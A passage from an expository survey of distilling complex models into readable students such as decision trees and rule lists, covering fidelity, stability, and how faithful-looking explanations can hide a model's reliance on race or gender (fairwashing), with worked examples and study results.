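The forests in these experiments were small, and Vidal and colleagues had reduced each continuous feature to ten values. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves still took 23 minutes on the breast cancer data set, and running time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version of the algorithm may not find the smallest tree but still guarantees an exact match. It took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with about four minutes for the original, and its trees had 20% more leaves. It also ran in under a minute on a data set with 50 features.

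A decision tree usually can't match a neural network exactly. The network's decision boundaries can slope, and no finite tree that tests one feature at a time can reproduce a sloping boundary exactly on continuous inputs.

### Soft trees

One way to deal with sloping boundaries is to let each test use all the features, as in the soft decision trees of Frosst and Hinton. Each internal node sends an input to the right with probability

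p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights w and the constant b define a line through the input space (or a plane, with more features), and β sets how abruptly the probability changes across it. A single node can therefore represent x₁ > x₂. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, and the tree predicts using the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate in Frosst and Hinton's experiments, but an explanation of one prediction would then have to include every node.

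Because the probabilities change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust all the nodes at once instead of fixing one split at a time. Unlike in the greedy algorithm, early splits can still change later in training, but this doesn't guarantee the best tree. Training often got stuck with nodes that sent nearly every input down the same branch, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty that pushes each node to use both branches equally. They weakened the penalty lower in the tree, where an even split may not make sense. For example, a node near the bottom might receive only images of 3s and 8s, in unequal numbers.

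Frosst and Hinton report accuracy instead of fidelity, but the accuracies of the network and the tree put upper and lower bounds on how often they agree. On handwritten digits, the network was right 99.21% of the time and the distilled tree 96.76%, so they agreed between 95.97% and 97.55% of the time. On a harder task, identifying capital letters from numerical measurements, a group of networks was right 95.9% of the time and the distilled tree 81.0%. They agreed between 76.9% and 85.1% of the time, even though the tree had nine levels and distillation had raised its accuracy from 78.0%.

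The soft tree for digits weights all 784 pixels at every internal node, so it has about 200,000 weights. Ordinary trees have simpler tests but need more of them. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) trained ordinary trees on the raw scores of a digit network that was 99.25% accurate. At every depth tested, these trees were more accurate than trees trained on the true labels. The experiment stopped at ten levels because deeper trees would be too hard to understand, but a full ten-level tree already has 1,023 tests.

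### Trees with additive leaves

Another option is to keep single-feature tests and put a small linear or additive model in each leaf. The bank's analyst might first separate salaried from self-employed applicants and then fit a linear score to the network's outputs for each group. The tests capture interactions, and the leaf models capture gradual effects that an ordinary tree can only approximate in steps.

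In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms for growing trees with linear models in the leaves. SLIM tries every feature and threshold, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use statistical tests to choose a feature and then look for a threshold.

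In one simulation, the data followed the formula y = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, plus a little noise, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. A linear student can't express the product x₂x₃, which accounts for 15% of the variance. If the tree cuts the range of x₃ into m equal parts, x₃ varies less within each part, and the share of variance that the student misses falls to 0.15/m². R² should therefore be 0.85 with one leaf, 0.963 with two and 0.9994 with sixteen. The measured R² was very close, at 0.963 for trees with about two leaves and 0.999 for those with about sixteen. The second leaf brought most of the improvement. An additive model with one pairwise term could have matched the formula exactly without any splits, so Herbinger and colleagues recommend comparing these trees with pairwise additive models when interactions are smooth.

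The trees are better suited to abrupt differences between groups. In another simulation, the slope for x₂ depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether x₁ was above average, so four linear models described the data completely. With a boosted-tree ensemble as the teacher, SLIM and GUIDE produced four leaves in every run at the main setting. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂ instead of on the features that controlled its slope, and they had more leaves and lower fidelity.

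All these teachers had learned from simple formulas with at most four features, so the scores are weak evidence of how faithful such trees would be to a network trained on real data. The leaves also give people more to read. Four leaves with forty features each would contain 160 weights, and curved effects would lead to more splits unless the leaves contained curves too.

### Training the teacher to resemble a tree

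If the teacher doesn't exist yet, its developers can train it so that a small tree will match it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, do this by adding a penalty to the network's ordinary training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · Ω

The penalty Ω is the average number of tests that an input passes through before it reaches a leaf in a decision tree fitted to the network's current predictions. Networks that only a deep tree can imitate therefore receive a large penalty. Gradient descent can't use Ω directly, because a small change in the network's weights can suddenly change the tree. A second, small neural network therefore learns to estimate Ω from the first network's weights, and gradient descent uses the estimate.

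A single tree for all inputs can be too restrictive, so experts first divide the inputs into regions that mean something to them, such as surgical and medical patients, and each region gets its own tree. Wu and colleagues found that penalising the sum of the path lengths oversimplified some regions while others stayed complex, so they penalise mainly the most complex regions. On an artificial task with five regions, a network trained with no penalty was 83% accurate, and the trees imitating it needed 17.9 tests on average. A penalty based on a single tree reduced this to 6.3 tests, with 85% accuracy. The regional penalty gave 8.2 tests and 93% accuracy. Accuracy probably rose because the penalty discouraged the network from fitting noise in the small training set.

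On six real data sets, including intensive care and HIV treatment, the trees agreed with their networks on 88% to 91% of examples. That is no higher than TREPAN's 86% to 96% on networks trained without such a penalty, though the tasks and tree sizes differ too much for a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues don't report how often a student that always predicts the most common class would agree with the networks. They also don't aim for perfect agreement, because they want the network to be free to depart from the tree on difficult cases. A stronger penalty brings fidelity close to 100% but lowers the network's accuracy towards that of ordinary decision trees, and the developers could then use the trees alone. At about 90% fidelity, the network keeps some of its advantage, but the tree's prediction differs from the network's for about one patient in ten. If the network departs from the tree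 as intended, these will often be the patients whose cases are hardest to judge.

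## Why do students fall short of what they could match, and differ from run to run?

The bank's tree disagrees with the network on 8% of applications. The limit of three tests might account for all of this, or there might be a better three-test tree that the analyst didn't find. To tell these cases apart, write D(s) for the share of all inputs on which a student s and the teacher choose different classes, and consider three students of the same type and size:

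- s* matches the teacher best over all inputs.
- sₙ matches it best on the n inputs in the distillation set.
- ŝ is the student that the fitting procedure returns.

The disagreement then splits into three parts:

D(ŝ) = D(s*) + [D(sₙ) − D(s*)] + [D(ŝ) − D(sₙ)]

The *capacity gap*, D(s*), remains because no student of this type and size can represent the teacher exactly. The *data gap*, D(sₙ) − D(s*), arises because the distillation set contains the teacher's outputs for only some inputs. The *search gap*, D(ŝ) − D(sₙ), arises because the fitting procedure doesn't find the best student for the distillation set.

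Suppose the best possible three-test tree would disagree with the network on 5% of applications. The tree that best matches the network on the analyst's 10,000 applications disagrees on 6% of new ones, and the tree the greedy algorithm finds disagrees on 8% of them. The capacity gap is 5 points, the data gap is 1 and the search gap is 2. More queries could remove at most 1 point, and a better search could remove 2. The search gap can be negative, because a student that fits the distillation set less closely sometimes does better on new inputs.

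### Students with the teacher's own architecture

A student network with the same architecture as its teacher has no capacity gap, because the teacher's own weights would make the student a perfect copy. Stanton and colleagues used this setup, called *self-distillation*, to study the other two gaps.

They began with LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on only 200 images, so it was right about 85% of the time, and then queried it on 60,000 digits and up to 698,000 other images of handwritten characters. When trained on enough of these images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, and so made about as many mistakes.

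The same approach worked much less well for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even when Stanton and colleagues enlarged the distillation set with artificial images. With small distillation sets, the students were more accurate than their teacher, so they could not have been copying it exactly. As agreement rose, their accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

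When the teacher was the average of five ResNet-56 networks, the best student reached 86% agreement. Doubling the student's depth added at most two or three points, which suggests that the gap is not mainly due to a single network lacking the capacity to copy five. Teachers made of more networks were easier to match, perhaps because averaging smooths out the scores of unlikely classes. Students fall short on text as well as photographs. When film reviews were classified as positive or negative, a student agreed with a teacher of the same design on 86.5% of test reviews.

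Stanton and colleagues tried to make up for limited data by querying the teacher on more varied images. Blending pairs of photographs produced the 86% agreement, but ordinary cropping and flipping gave 84.5% at the same temperature. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures of house numbers made agreement worse. In another experiment, they trained teachers on half the photographs and queried them on the other half. Students trained on this unseen half matched the teacher better on test images than students trained on the teacher's own training images, but the best agreement was still about 85%.

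Stanton and colleagues conclude that the search gap is the main obstacle, but their results for ResNet-56 suggest that the data gap matters too. With ordinary cropping and flipping, the student chose the same class as the teacher for almost every training image, so the search had largely succeeded, yet the two still disagreed on about 15% of test images. Many networks can match the teacher on the training images and differ from it elsewhere. Adding images to rule out more of these networks can narrow the data gap but widen the search gap. When Stanton and colleagues added rotated, upside-down and recoloured images, the student could no longer match the teacher even on the images it learned from, and agreement there fell to 60% in self-distillation. But in the experiments with five-network teachers, this combination gave better test agreement than some milder changes under which the student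 matched the teacher more closely on the training images.

The clearest case of a search gap involves ResNet-20, a smaller network. After 300 passes through the training data, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of training inputs, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. A different optimiser did worse. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

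starting weights = λ · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

The student settled on a poor solution when λ was 0.25 or below, but reached nearly 100% agreement when λ was 0.375. Ordinary training had therefore missed an almost perfect student. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't help, with 77.1% agreement on test images compared with 77.2% from a random start. Using the teacher's final weights isn't a practical remedy for someone who wants an explanation, because a student with the teacher's architecture is as hard to read as the teacher.

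### Later studies, and what carries over to trees

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of data available to the student. Agreement with the teacher fell short of 100% at every size, which supports the earlier finding. But across data sets and sizes, students that gained more accuracy from distillation also gained more agreement, which qualifies the view that accuracy has little to do with matching the teacher. The accuracy gain varied with the amount of data. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, a student reached 61% accuracy by learning from the teacher, compared with 35% by learning from the true labels. With all the images, the advantage was only two points.

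That correlation doesn't show that copying the teacher caused the improvement, because a student that becomes more accurate tends to agree more often with an accurate teacher. Comparing each student with one trained on an unrelated teacher would help separate the two effects.

Language models gave a different result in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), which distilled larger models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was negative on all six sets of mathematical problems, but clearly so on only two. It was not reliably different from zero on any of the eight sets of commonsense questions. "Performance" may mean improvement here, as it seems to in the paper's analysis of model size. If so, the negative correlations could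 partly be because students that already agreed with a good teacher had less room to improve. The students were also smaller than their teachers, so these results can't separate the capacity gap from the other two.

All these students are neural networks, and only part of the evidence applies to readable students. Self-distillation removes the capacity gap by design, but a tree with three tests usually has a large one. Greedy tree-growing has no starting weights, and its search gap comes from never revising an early split. Where an exact search is practical, comparing its tree with the greedy one on new inputs estimates that gap. A linear student fitted with squared error has no search gap, because least squares finds the best weights directly. Soft decision trees learn by gradient descent, as networks do, so Stanton and colleagues' warning probably applies most to them.

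### One teacher, several trees

A new distillation set can produce a different student even if the teacher stays the same. If missed payments and debts separate the bank's approvals from its refusals almost equally well, small random differences between samples will decide which one a greedy algorithm tests first, and every later test depends on that choice.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a random forest to predict whether a mass on a mammogram was malignant, using data on 961 cases, and kept the forest fixed. In each of 100 runs, they drew 1,000 new synthetic cases, queried the forest and selected a tree with three levels. Four trees accounted for 91 of the 100 runs:

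| Runs | First test | Second test, on both branches | Age band tested in one of the four resulting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Irregular shape | Well-defined margin | 30 to 45 |
| 20 | Irregular shape | Well-defined margin | 45 to 60 |
| 18 | Well-defined margin | Irregular shape | 30 to 45 |
| 9 | Well-defined margin | Irregular shape | 45 to 60 |

The 91 runs produced only two ways of grouping the cases, and these differ in a single age test. The most common tree and the third sort cases into exactly the same eight groups, because they apply the same tests in a different order. The same is true of the second and fourth. Even so, someone who saw the most common tree might conclude that the forest relies mainly on shape, while someone who saw the third might conclude that it relies mainly on the margin.

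On a second data set, with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 breast samples, the most common tree appeared in only 11% of runs. Some trees began with the radius of the largest nuclei and others with their perimeter. These two features measure nearly the same thing, so a small change in the data can easily determine which one a tree starts with.

### Querying until the choice settles

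Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, use extra queries to stabilise a tree one split at a time. At each node, they compare the best test with every rival and estimate the probability that a fresh sample of the same size would reverse the order. If d is the observed difference in Gini impurity, n the number of queries and σ²/n the variance of that difference, the probability is

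p = P(Z > √n · d / (√2 · σ)),

where Z follows a standard bell curve. The √2 appears because both the present sample and the imagined new one vary by chance. Adding up p over all rivals gives an upper limit on the probability of choosing a different test. If the total exceeds a tolerance, such as 5%, the algorithm draws more queries.

For a single rival, the number needed is roughly

n′ = n · (z₀.₀₅ / z_p)²,

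where z_p is the value that Z exceeds with probability p. If 1,000 queries leave a 20% chance of reversal, n′ is 1,000 × (1.645 / 0.842)², or about 3,800. The required number grows quickly as the tests become more alike, since halving d quadruples it. Two equally good tests would never be settled, so the analyst has to set a maximum.

The 2022 method applies the same reasoning to whole students, which makes it usable for models that have no splits. For trees, it works as follows:

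1. Draw 100 synthetic data sets, query the teacher and fit a tree to each.
2. Group the trees by structure, meaning which feature each node tests, and ignore the thresholds.
3. Draw a new sample of n inputs, measure each tree's average loss against the teacher's predictions, and keep the best tree from each group.
4. Compare the overall winner with the best tree from every other group, using the formula above with d as the difference in average loss.
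5. If the probabilities add up to more than 5%, increase n and start again from step 1, up to a maximum of 100,000.

Suppose two trees differ in average loss by 0.01, and the difference on a single input has a standard deviation of 0.3. Determining which tree is better takes about 4,900 queries. If the average difference is only 0.002, it takes about 122,000. That exceeds the maximum number of queries, so the procedure stops at the maximum and returns the tree with the lower average loss so far.

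Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested the method on trees, on ordered lists of if-then rules, and on short formulas built from sums and products of features. The table gives the share of 100 runs that produced the most common structure:

| Data | Student | 1,000 queries | Up to 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammograms | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammograms | Formula | 66% | 83% |
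| Cell nuclei | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Cell nuclei | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Cell nuclei | Formula | 48% | 95% |

Another remedy is to repeat the search and keep the most frequent result, as Lu and Lee do for each split of their trees. The rule lists for mammograms show how this could fail with too few queries. At 1,000 queries, the three most common lists appeared in 21, 20 and 19 of the 100 runs, so a vote would have chosen among them almost at random. With larger samples, the list that had appeared in 19 runs appeared in 94.

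With the same maximum, the split-by-split method produced its most common tree in 80% of runs on the mammograms but in only 14% on the cell nuclei. Zhou and colleagues (2022) suspect that the inconsistency comes from testing splits in sequence, because each choice depends on earlier ones. Another likely reason is that the older method has to distinguish neighbouring thresholds of the same feature, which the newer one ignores.

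Neither method makes large trees stable with a reasonable amount of computation. A full three-level tree has seven tests, which allows about 22 billion structures with 30 features. A seven-level tree has 127 tests, and the number of possible structures has 188 digits. Many of these structures match the teacher almost equally well. On the cell nuclei, the 2022 method did not visibly improve seven-level trees. Drawing each feature independently made three-level trees more stable, but the inputs that separate the candidate trees may then be combinations of feature values that rarely occur.

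More queries also can't remove variation that comes from the teacher. If the researchers had trained the forest on other patients, its predictions would have changed, and perhaps the tree as well. Statisticians can estimate this variation for random forests, and Zhou and colleagues use the estimate in the 2018 paper to decide when to stop growing the tree. They test whether the forest's predictions within a leaf vary more than chance in its training data would explain. In their experiments, they usually still found such variation below the depth at which people normally stop. This test is useful for learning about the disease, but an auditor of one particular forest also needs to know about the quirks it picked up by chance from its training data, since they affect real decisions.

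### Stability of trees with linear leaves

Herbinger and colleagues compared the groups that trees form instead of the tests they contain. They used the *Rand index*, which is the share of input pairs on which two trees agree, either because both trees put the two inputs in the same leaf or because both separate them. Suppose one tree groups four applicants as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The trees agree on three of the six pairs, so the index is 0.5. It would be 1 for the two mammogram trees that apply the same tests in a different order.

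They calculated the index for SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, comparing only trees with equal numbers of leaves. No algorithm was the most stable on every task. For a smooth interaction and a boosted-tree teacher, MOB and CTree formed more consistent groups than SLIM and GUIDE, at least in the smaller trees. MOB's trees also varied less in size, with 11 to 15 leaves over 100 runs, compared with 8 to 17 for SLIM and GUIDE. When groups differed abruptly, SLIM and GUIDE were more stable, always growing four leaves, while the size of MOB's and CTree's trees varied widely. When the data contained both kinds of interaction, MOB and CTree were more consistent on average, but SLIM and GUIDE matched the teacher slightly better for a given number of leaves.

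These figures probably mix two sources of variation, because each run seems to have used a newly trained teacher as well as new data. They can help an analyst choose an algorithm, but they don't show how much its trees would vary for one fixed teacher.

### What an unstable student can still support

If the bank replaces the network with the tree, it doesn't matter that another sample would have produced a different tree, because this one makes the decisions. A fidelity score measured on new applications is also valid for this tree, no matter how much chance affected the choice of its tests.

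Claims about the network need more support, so the analyst can refit the tree on 100 fresh sets of queries and count how often each finding recurs. Suppose missed payments appear in all 100 trees but come first in only 60, and the debt threshold varies from 15% to 30%. The analyst can then tell the credit committee that small trees consistently use missed payments to match the network, but should leave out the order of the tests and the exact threshold of 20%.

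Such partial stability occurs in practice. S-LIME, a version of LIME that also draws queries until its choices settle, selected the same top three features for the mammogram forest in every run, but the fourth and fifth varied. A reader could rely on those three as a stable result of the method, but not on the rest of the list. A feature's absence is even weaker evidence, because a tree that tests the radius of a nucleus may not need to test the perimeter, and a tree built from the next sample could test the perimeter instead.

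The analyst can also check individual predictions. If 98 of the 100 trees predict a refusal for an applicant, that prediction hardly depends on the sample, even if the trees use different tests. If only 55 do, a single tree's path is a poor basis for a letter explaining the decision. Averaging all 100 trees would probably match the network better than most single trees do, but nobody could read the combined model either.

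## If two models make the same predictions, do they use the inputs the same way?

Suppose, as before, that missed payments appear in all 100 of the analyst's refitted trees. Even if a tree's predictions match the network's perfectly, the tree's reliance on missed payments doesn't show that the network relies on them too.

Here, a model relies on a feature if changing that feature while holding the others fixed would change some of its predictions. A fidelity score doesn't measure this, because the analyst calculates it by comparing the two models on applications as they arrive, without changing individual features.

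Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the idea behind the inference the "Model Assumption": two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found it implicit in much of the research on explaining language models and stated it so that people could examine it. Two models that work the same way must give the same answers, so a student that often disagrees with its teacher must work differently. A low fidelity score can therefore refute an explanation. But two models can also reach the same predictions through different reasoning, so a high score can't confirm one.

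### Two features that are always equal

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, give a simple counterexample. Every input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal and follow a bell curve around zero. The teacher outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the student outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. They agree on every input that occurs, so fidelity is 100%, yet they use different features. They would disagree on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, but the data contain no such input. If x₂ is a feature that people would object to, such as race, and x₁ is one they would accept, anyone who relies on the student to explain the teacher will be falsely reassured about what the teacher uses.

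A student can also split the effect between two equal features, as additive students can, and may even reverse the direction of one feature's effect. The rule "5x₁ − 4x₂ is at least zero" matches this teacher perfectly, yet raising x₂ alone would lower the student's score, although it can only help in the teacher. A student with perfect fidelity can therefore still be wrong about the direction of a feature's effect.

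Real features are seldom exactly equal, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem covers the imperfect case. In words, a misleading student exists whenever the remaining features can reconstruct the hidden one well enough. The theorem uses three quantities:

- e is the share of inputs on which the teacher disagrees with its best readable student, when the student may use any feature.
- r is the share on which the teacher disagrees with the best complex model that leaves out the prohibited features.
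- a is the extra disagreement that results from leaving those features out of a readable student of that complex model.

Some readable student without the prohibited features then disagrees with the teacher on at most e + 2r + a of inputs. If e is 2%, r is 1% and a is 0.5%, some such student has at least 95.5% fidelity without using race. r appears twice because the proof goes from the teacher to the complex substitute and back.

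The theorem is most worrying when other features, such as a postcode, carry much of the same information as race. But r can also be small because race changes few decisions. Suppose a network refuses 1% of applicants purely because of their race and judges everyone else on their finances. A student that copies only the financial part agrees with the network on 99% of applicants, even if nothing else in the data is correlated with race. The bank's tree disagrees with the bank's network on 8% of applications, and these could include every decision that depended on some feature missing from the tree.

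### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such student models would mislead people who knew the subject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The task was to predict from 37 features who would flee or commit a new crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use. The law students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

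The researchers then built a teacher that did the opposite, using race and gender and leaving out the two favoured features. It was a set of nested if-then rules, and it was right for 83.3% of test defendants. Because the teacher was itself readable, they could show it to some participants and find out how many would trust it if they knew how it worked. They also trained three students on its predictions, and showed each of 41 law students either the teacher or one of the three:

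| Model shown | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Participants who would trust the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| First student | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second student | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third student | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Participants said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. Most of those who saw a student model that left out race and gender said yes, although they had read a warning that the explanations were only correlational. They later explained their answers mainly by whether race and gender appeared.

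Each group had only about ten people, so one person's answer moved a percentage by about ten points. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% probably isn't. A reader could not have used fidelity to tell the students apart, since the second and third students differ in fidelity by 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test set.

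Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's *plausibility* (how convincing people find it) from its *faithfulness* (how accurately it reflects the model's own process). They use the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The third bail student model is close to that case. It also supports their advice to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, since the law students preferred the model that matched their idea of a good bail decision.

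In a follow-up, six other law students could explore several explanations of the same teacher model, for example by asking how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the teacher. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that much of the harm came from showing people a single student model that someone else had chosen.

### A student that uses a feature its teacher ignores

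The opposite mistake is also possible. Imagine a risk score that depends only on age and is 8 at age 20, 4 at age 40 and 3 at age 60. In group A, half the people are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The following linear student reproduces every score exactly:

score = 9 − 0.125 × age + 1.5 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

The score does not depend on group membership. The student matches the score with an R² of 1, but an analyst who read the student's weights would conclude that the score penalises members of group A by 1.5 points. The student has a group term because the effect of age is not linear, and in these data group membership accounts for the error that a linear age term leaves.

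Rudin, Wang and Coker argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that a similar problem undermines ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that African-American defendants had higher scores even after controlling for criminal history and sex. But the regression assumed that the effect of age was linear. The documentation from the company that developed COMPAS also describes the effect as linear.

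Rudin and her co-authors checked this by plotting scores against age. They assumed that, at most ages, at least one person in the data has the lowest-risk value for every other input to the score. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores at each age would then form a straight line, but they form a curve. The researchers estimate that the general score falls by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

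That is weaker than showing that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin and colleagues had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the subscales of the general score, and nobody outside the company can check their reconstruction. They point out that missing items are also a problem for additive student models of COMPAS, which can fit a nonlinear effect of age. If age is correlated with answers that the analyst doesn't have, the student model's age curve will absorb some of their effect. Whether a student model includes a feature or leaves it out, it can't prove by itself whether the original model uses that feature. For example, the flat curves in the student model of the Chicago police score could not by themselves have ruled out that the score used race.

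### Directions the data leave free

In the example with two equal features, all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. If two models agree along that line, their outputs change in the same way along it, but they may change differently when an input moves off the line.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, extend this to data with many features. They assume that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Photographs are a typical case, since almost all combinations of pixels look like noise. They prove that for any smooth classifier, there is another that gives the same output everywhere on the surface but has any chosen slopes in the directions leading off it.

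Many attribution methods depend on those slopes. If the surface has d dimensions and the data has D features, the second classifier's attributions can match any chosen target to within a mean squared error of d/D, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the bound would be 0.026, so the attributions could form almost any pattern.

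Anders and colleagues illustrate the point with a bank whose lending score is

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. The bank wants to hide its discrimination, so it adds taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a single decision. With a multiple of 1,000, the score becomes

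0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes.

One common attribution method multiplies each weight by the feature's value. For a man with an income of 1, gender then contributes 0.9, income 400.1 and taxes −400, so ranking the features by the size of their contributions puts gender last. But gender's weight is still 0.9, and switching an applicant's gender alone would change either score by 1.8. No other feature could take gender's place, so the bank could only hide its effect behind two huge terms that nearly cancel. When another feature can take a prohibited feature's place, as in the example with equal features, the prohibited feature can disappear completely.

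The method also worked on neural networks that classify images. Anders and colleagues trained a second network to give the same outputs as the first, but with attributions that formed a picture of the number 42. The attributions had a similarity of about 0.8 to this picture, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent.

In these cases, the model being explained was deliberately manipulated, but the same geometry applies to a student and its teacher. If an analyst trains the student only on the teacher's outputs for real inputs, that training doesn't determine how the student responds off the surface. Anders and colleagues describe a network's slopes in directions that lead off the surface as essentially random.

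Their remedy is to keep only the part of an attribution that describes movement along the surface. In the lending example, both scores then have weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. The discrimination is visible again, but the weights no longer distinguish the score that uses taxes heavily from the one that ignores them. Similarly, if one model's score is x₁, another's is x₂, and the two features are always equal, the method gives each feature a weight of 0.5 in both models. The corrected attributions describe how predictions vary across real inputs and can't show which of two inseparable features a model uses. Finding the surface can also be slow, and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of colour photographs.

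A developer can instead train the student to match the teacher's explanations as well as its outputs. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) does this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards similar explanations. The paper reports higher accuracy, closer agreement with the teacher and more similar explanations. If the explanations depend on slopes, they contain information about the teacher that its outputs on real inputs don't. But the method was designed to compress large models into smaller ones, and an auditor who receives only a model's decisions may have no explanations to match.

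### Searching for a fair-looking student

When several students match an unfair teacher about equally well, its owner can publish the one that looks fairest. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named the practice and wrote an algorithm that does it systematically. The algorithm searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · K.

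This is the ordinary objective for a student, with the number of rules K as the measure of complexity, plus a term for unfairness. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. Raising β makes the search care more about the gap and less about copying the teacher. Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings, kept those with at most half the teacher's gap, and chose the most faithful. The teachers were random forests:

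| Task | Teacher's gap | Student's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women and men | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second in the forest that predicted income and last in its student. For predicting reoffending, race fell from fifth in the original model to thirteenth in the student. A careful reader might reject a student with 74.8% fidelity but accept one with 90.8% as a reasonable explanation.

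A student can hide a gap between how the teacher treats two groups and lose little fidelity. Suppose women are a third of the bank's applicants, and the network approves 60% of men and 45% of women. A student could copy every decision about men, approve every woman the network approves, and also approve another 15% of the women. It would show no gap in approval rates, yet it would agree with the network on 95% of applications. The smaller the group, the less fidelity the student loses by misrepresenting how the teacher treats it.

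Aïvodji and colleagues also looked for explanations of single decisions. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable income prediction, they searched for a rule list that gave her the same prediction but treated men and women alike among people similar to her. At the strongest setting, they found one for every woman. This was an easy test to pass, because fidelity here meant matching the forest on one person, so a rule that refused her and everyone like her would qualify. Even so, the result means that a rejected applicant learns very little from a single local explanation that the company has chosen.

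Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the global search with four data sets, four kinds of teacher, three kinds of student and four measures of unfairness. Linear students with less than half the teacher's unfairness had fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit-card default. Students trained without a fairness target had similar fidelity. The result is least surprising for credit-card default, where the teachers' unfairness was at most 4 points, so there was little to hide. Unfairness was largest for reoffending, 14 to 31 points depending on the measure, and concealing it reduced fidelity the most.

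The disguise also worked on people whose data the researchers had not used to build the student, so testing it on a fresh sample would seldom expose it. It also worked when the teacher was replaced with a different model. One student of a neural network that predicts income matched that network on 95% of cases and three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%, which is unsurprising because accurate models of the same data usually agree. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old explanation.

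Auditors can check whether the student's fidelity differs between groups. In the bank example, the student agrees with the network on 100% of men but only 85% of women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes such differences as a warning sign, but adds that any imperfect student will show some, and that fairwashing can't be eliminated in general. A more careful bank could also avoid the difference by having its student approve an extra 7.5% of women and refuse an extra 7.5% of men. The student would then approve 52.5% of each sex and agree with the network on 92.5% of each. Auditors could still detect the manipulation from the direction of the errors, since all the errors for women would be approvals and all those for men would be refusals.

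An auditor who can query the teacher can compare its approvals of men and women directly, without using a student. Fairwashing is therefore a danger mainly when the company shows outsiders the student but withholds the teacher. Even then, an auditor can ask the company to report the lowest and highest unfairness among all students above a given fidelity. Aïvodji and colleagues calculated this range for linear students and found that it was wider for predicting income than for predicting reoffending, so a fair-looking student was weaker evidence of a fair teacher on the income task.

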